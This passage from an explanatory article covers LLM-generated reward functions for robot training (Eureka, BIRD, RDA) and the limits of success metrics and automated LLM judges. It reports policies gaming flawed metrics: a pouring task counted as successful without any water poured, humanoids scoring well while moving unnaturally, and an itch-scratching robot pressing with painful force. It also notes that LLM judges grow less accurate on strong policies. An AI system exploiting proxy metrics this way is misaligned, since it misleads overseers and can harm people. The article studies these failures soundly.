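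More rounds of feedback did not always help either. With a budget of 16 reward functions, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which were harder.

Later rounds mostly changed coefficients. The BIRD paper tested whether these changes brought the rewards closer to the benchmark's own, using the EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions have the same best policies, and unrelated functions score about 0.7. For four methods on ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only one of 40 cases, and rose in ten. The search was therefore not gradually recovering the benchmark's formula, even though the agents improved.

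The researchers then tried 24 combinations of design choices on four tasks. The best one added five simple choices to RDA and clearly outperformed it. A version that ranked rewards by the benchmark's own measure clearly outperformed REvolve. This version ranked first overall and the other second, ahead of all six earlier methods. Neither treats the terms and the weights separately.

### Someone still has to judge the agents

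All of these searches need the metric F or a substitute for it. F can be easier to write than a training reward, because it can be a simple yes or no at the end of an attempt, which would often be too sparse to train on. But Ma, Subramanian and colleagues point out that designing a good metric is not necessarily easier than designing the reward.

In one of Eureka's tasks, the metric doesn't measure what the task requires. Two robot hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the benchmark counts an attempt as a success if the spout comes within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. By this measure, one round of Eureka, starting from an expert's reward function, raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The metric gives a search no basis for selecting a reward function that gets the water into the bucket over one that only brings the spout close.

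The humanoids in BIRD had a similar problem, since all nine policies that scored well at walking or crawling moved unnaturally. Across good and bad policies for these two tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. A better search for terms and weights would not fix these problems, because these policies already scored well on the benchmark's measure.

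People can supply what the metric leaves out. Ma, Liang and colleagues had a person guide Eureka with written comments on how a humanoid ran, instead of the usual statistics. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than the one from the ordinary search, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

A language model can take over some of the judging. In the Gran Turismo study, GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges 74% of the time, almost as often as the judges agreed with one another (79%). GPT-4.1 was given video along with the game's data on speed and position. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%. RDA's judge is given only images, which may be why RDA was less consistent on tasks where success depends on force or contact.

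Automatic judges may also become less accurate as agents improve. In BIRD, Claude Opus 5 rated poor policies about as accurately as people did, but its ratings of high-scoring policies were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge would have trouble telling a good policy from a very good one. The judge also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this by watching the clips, and rendered them again.
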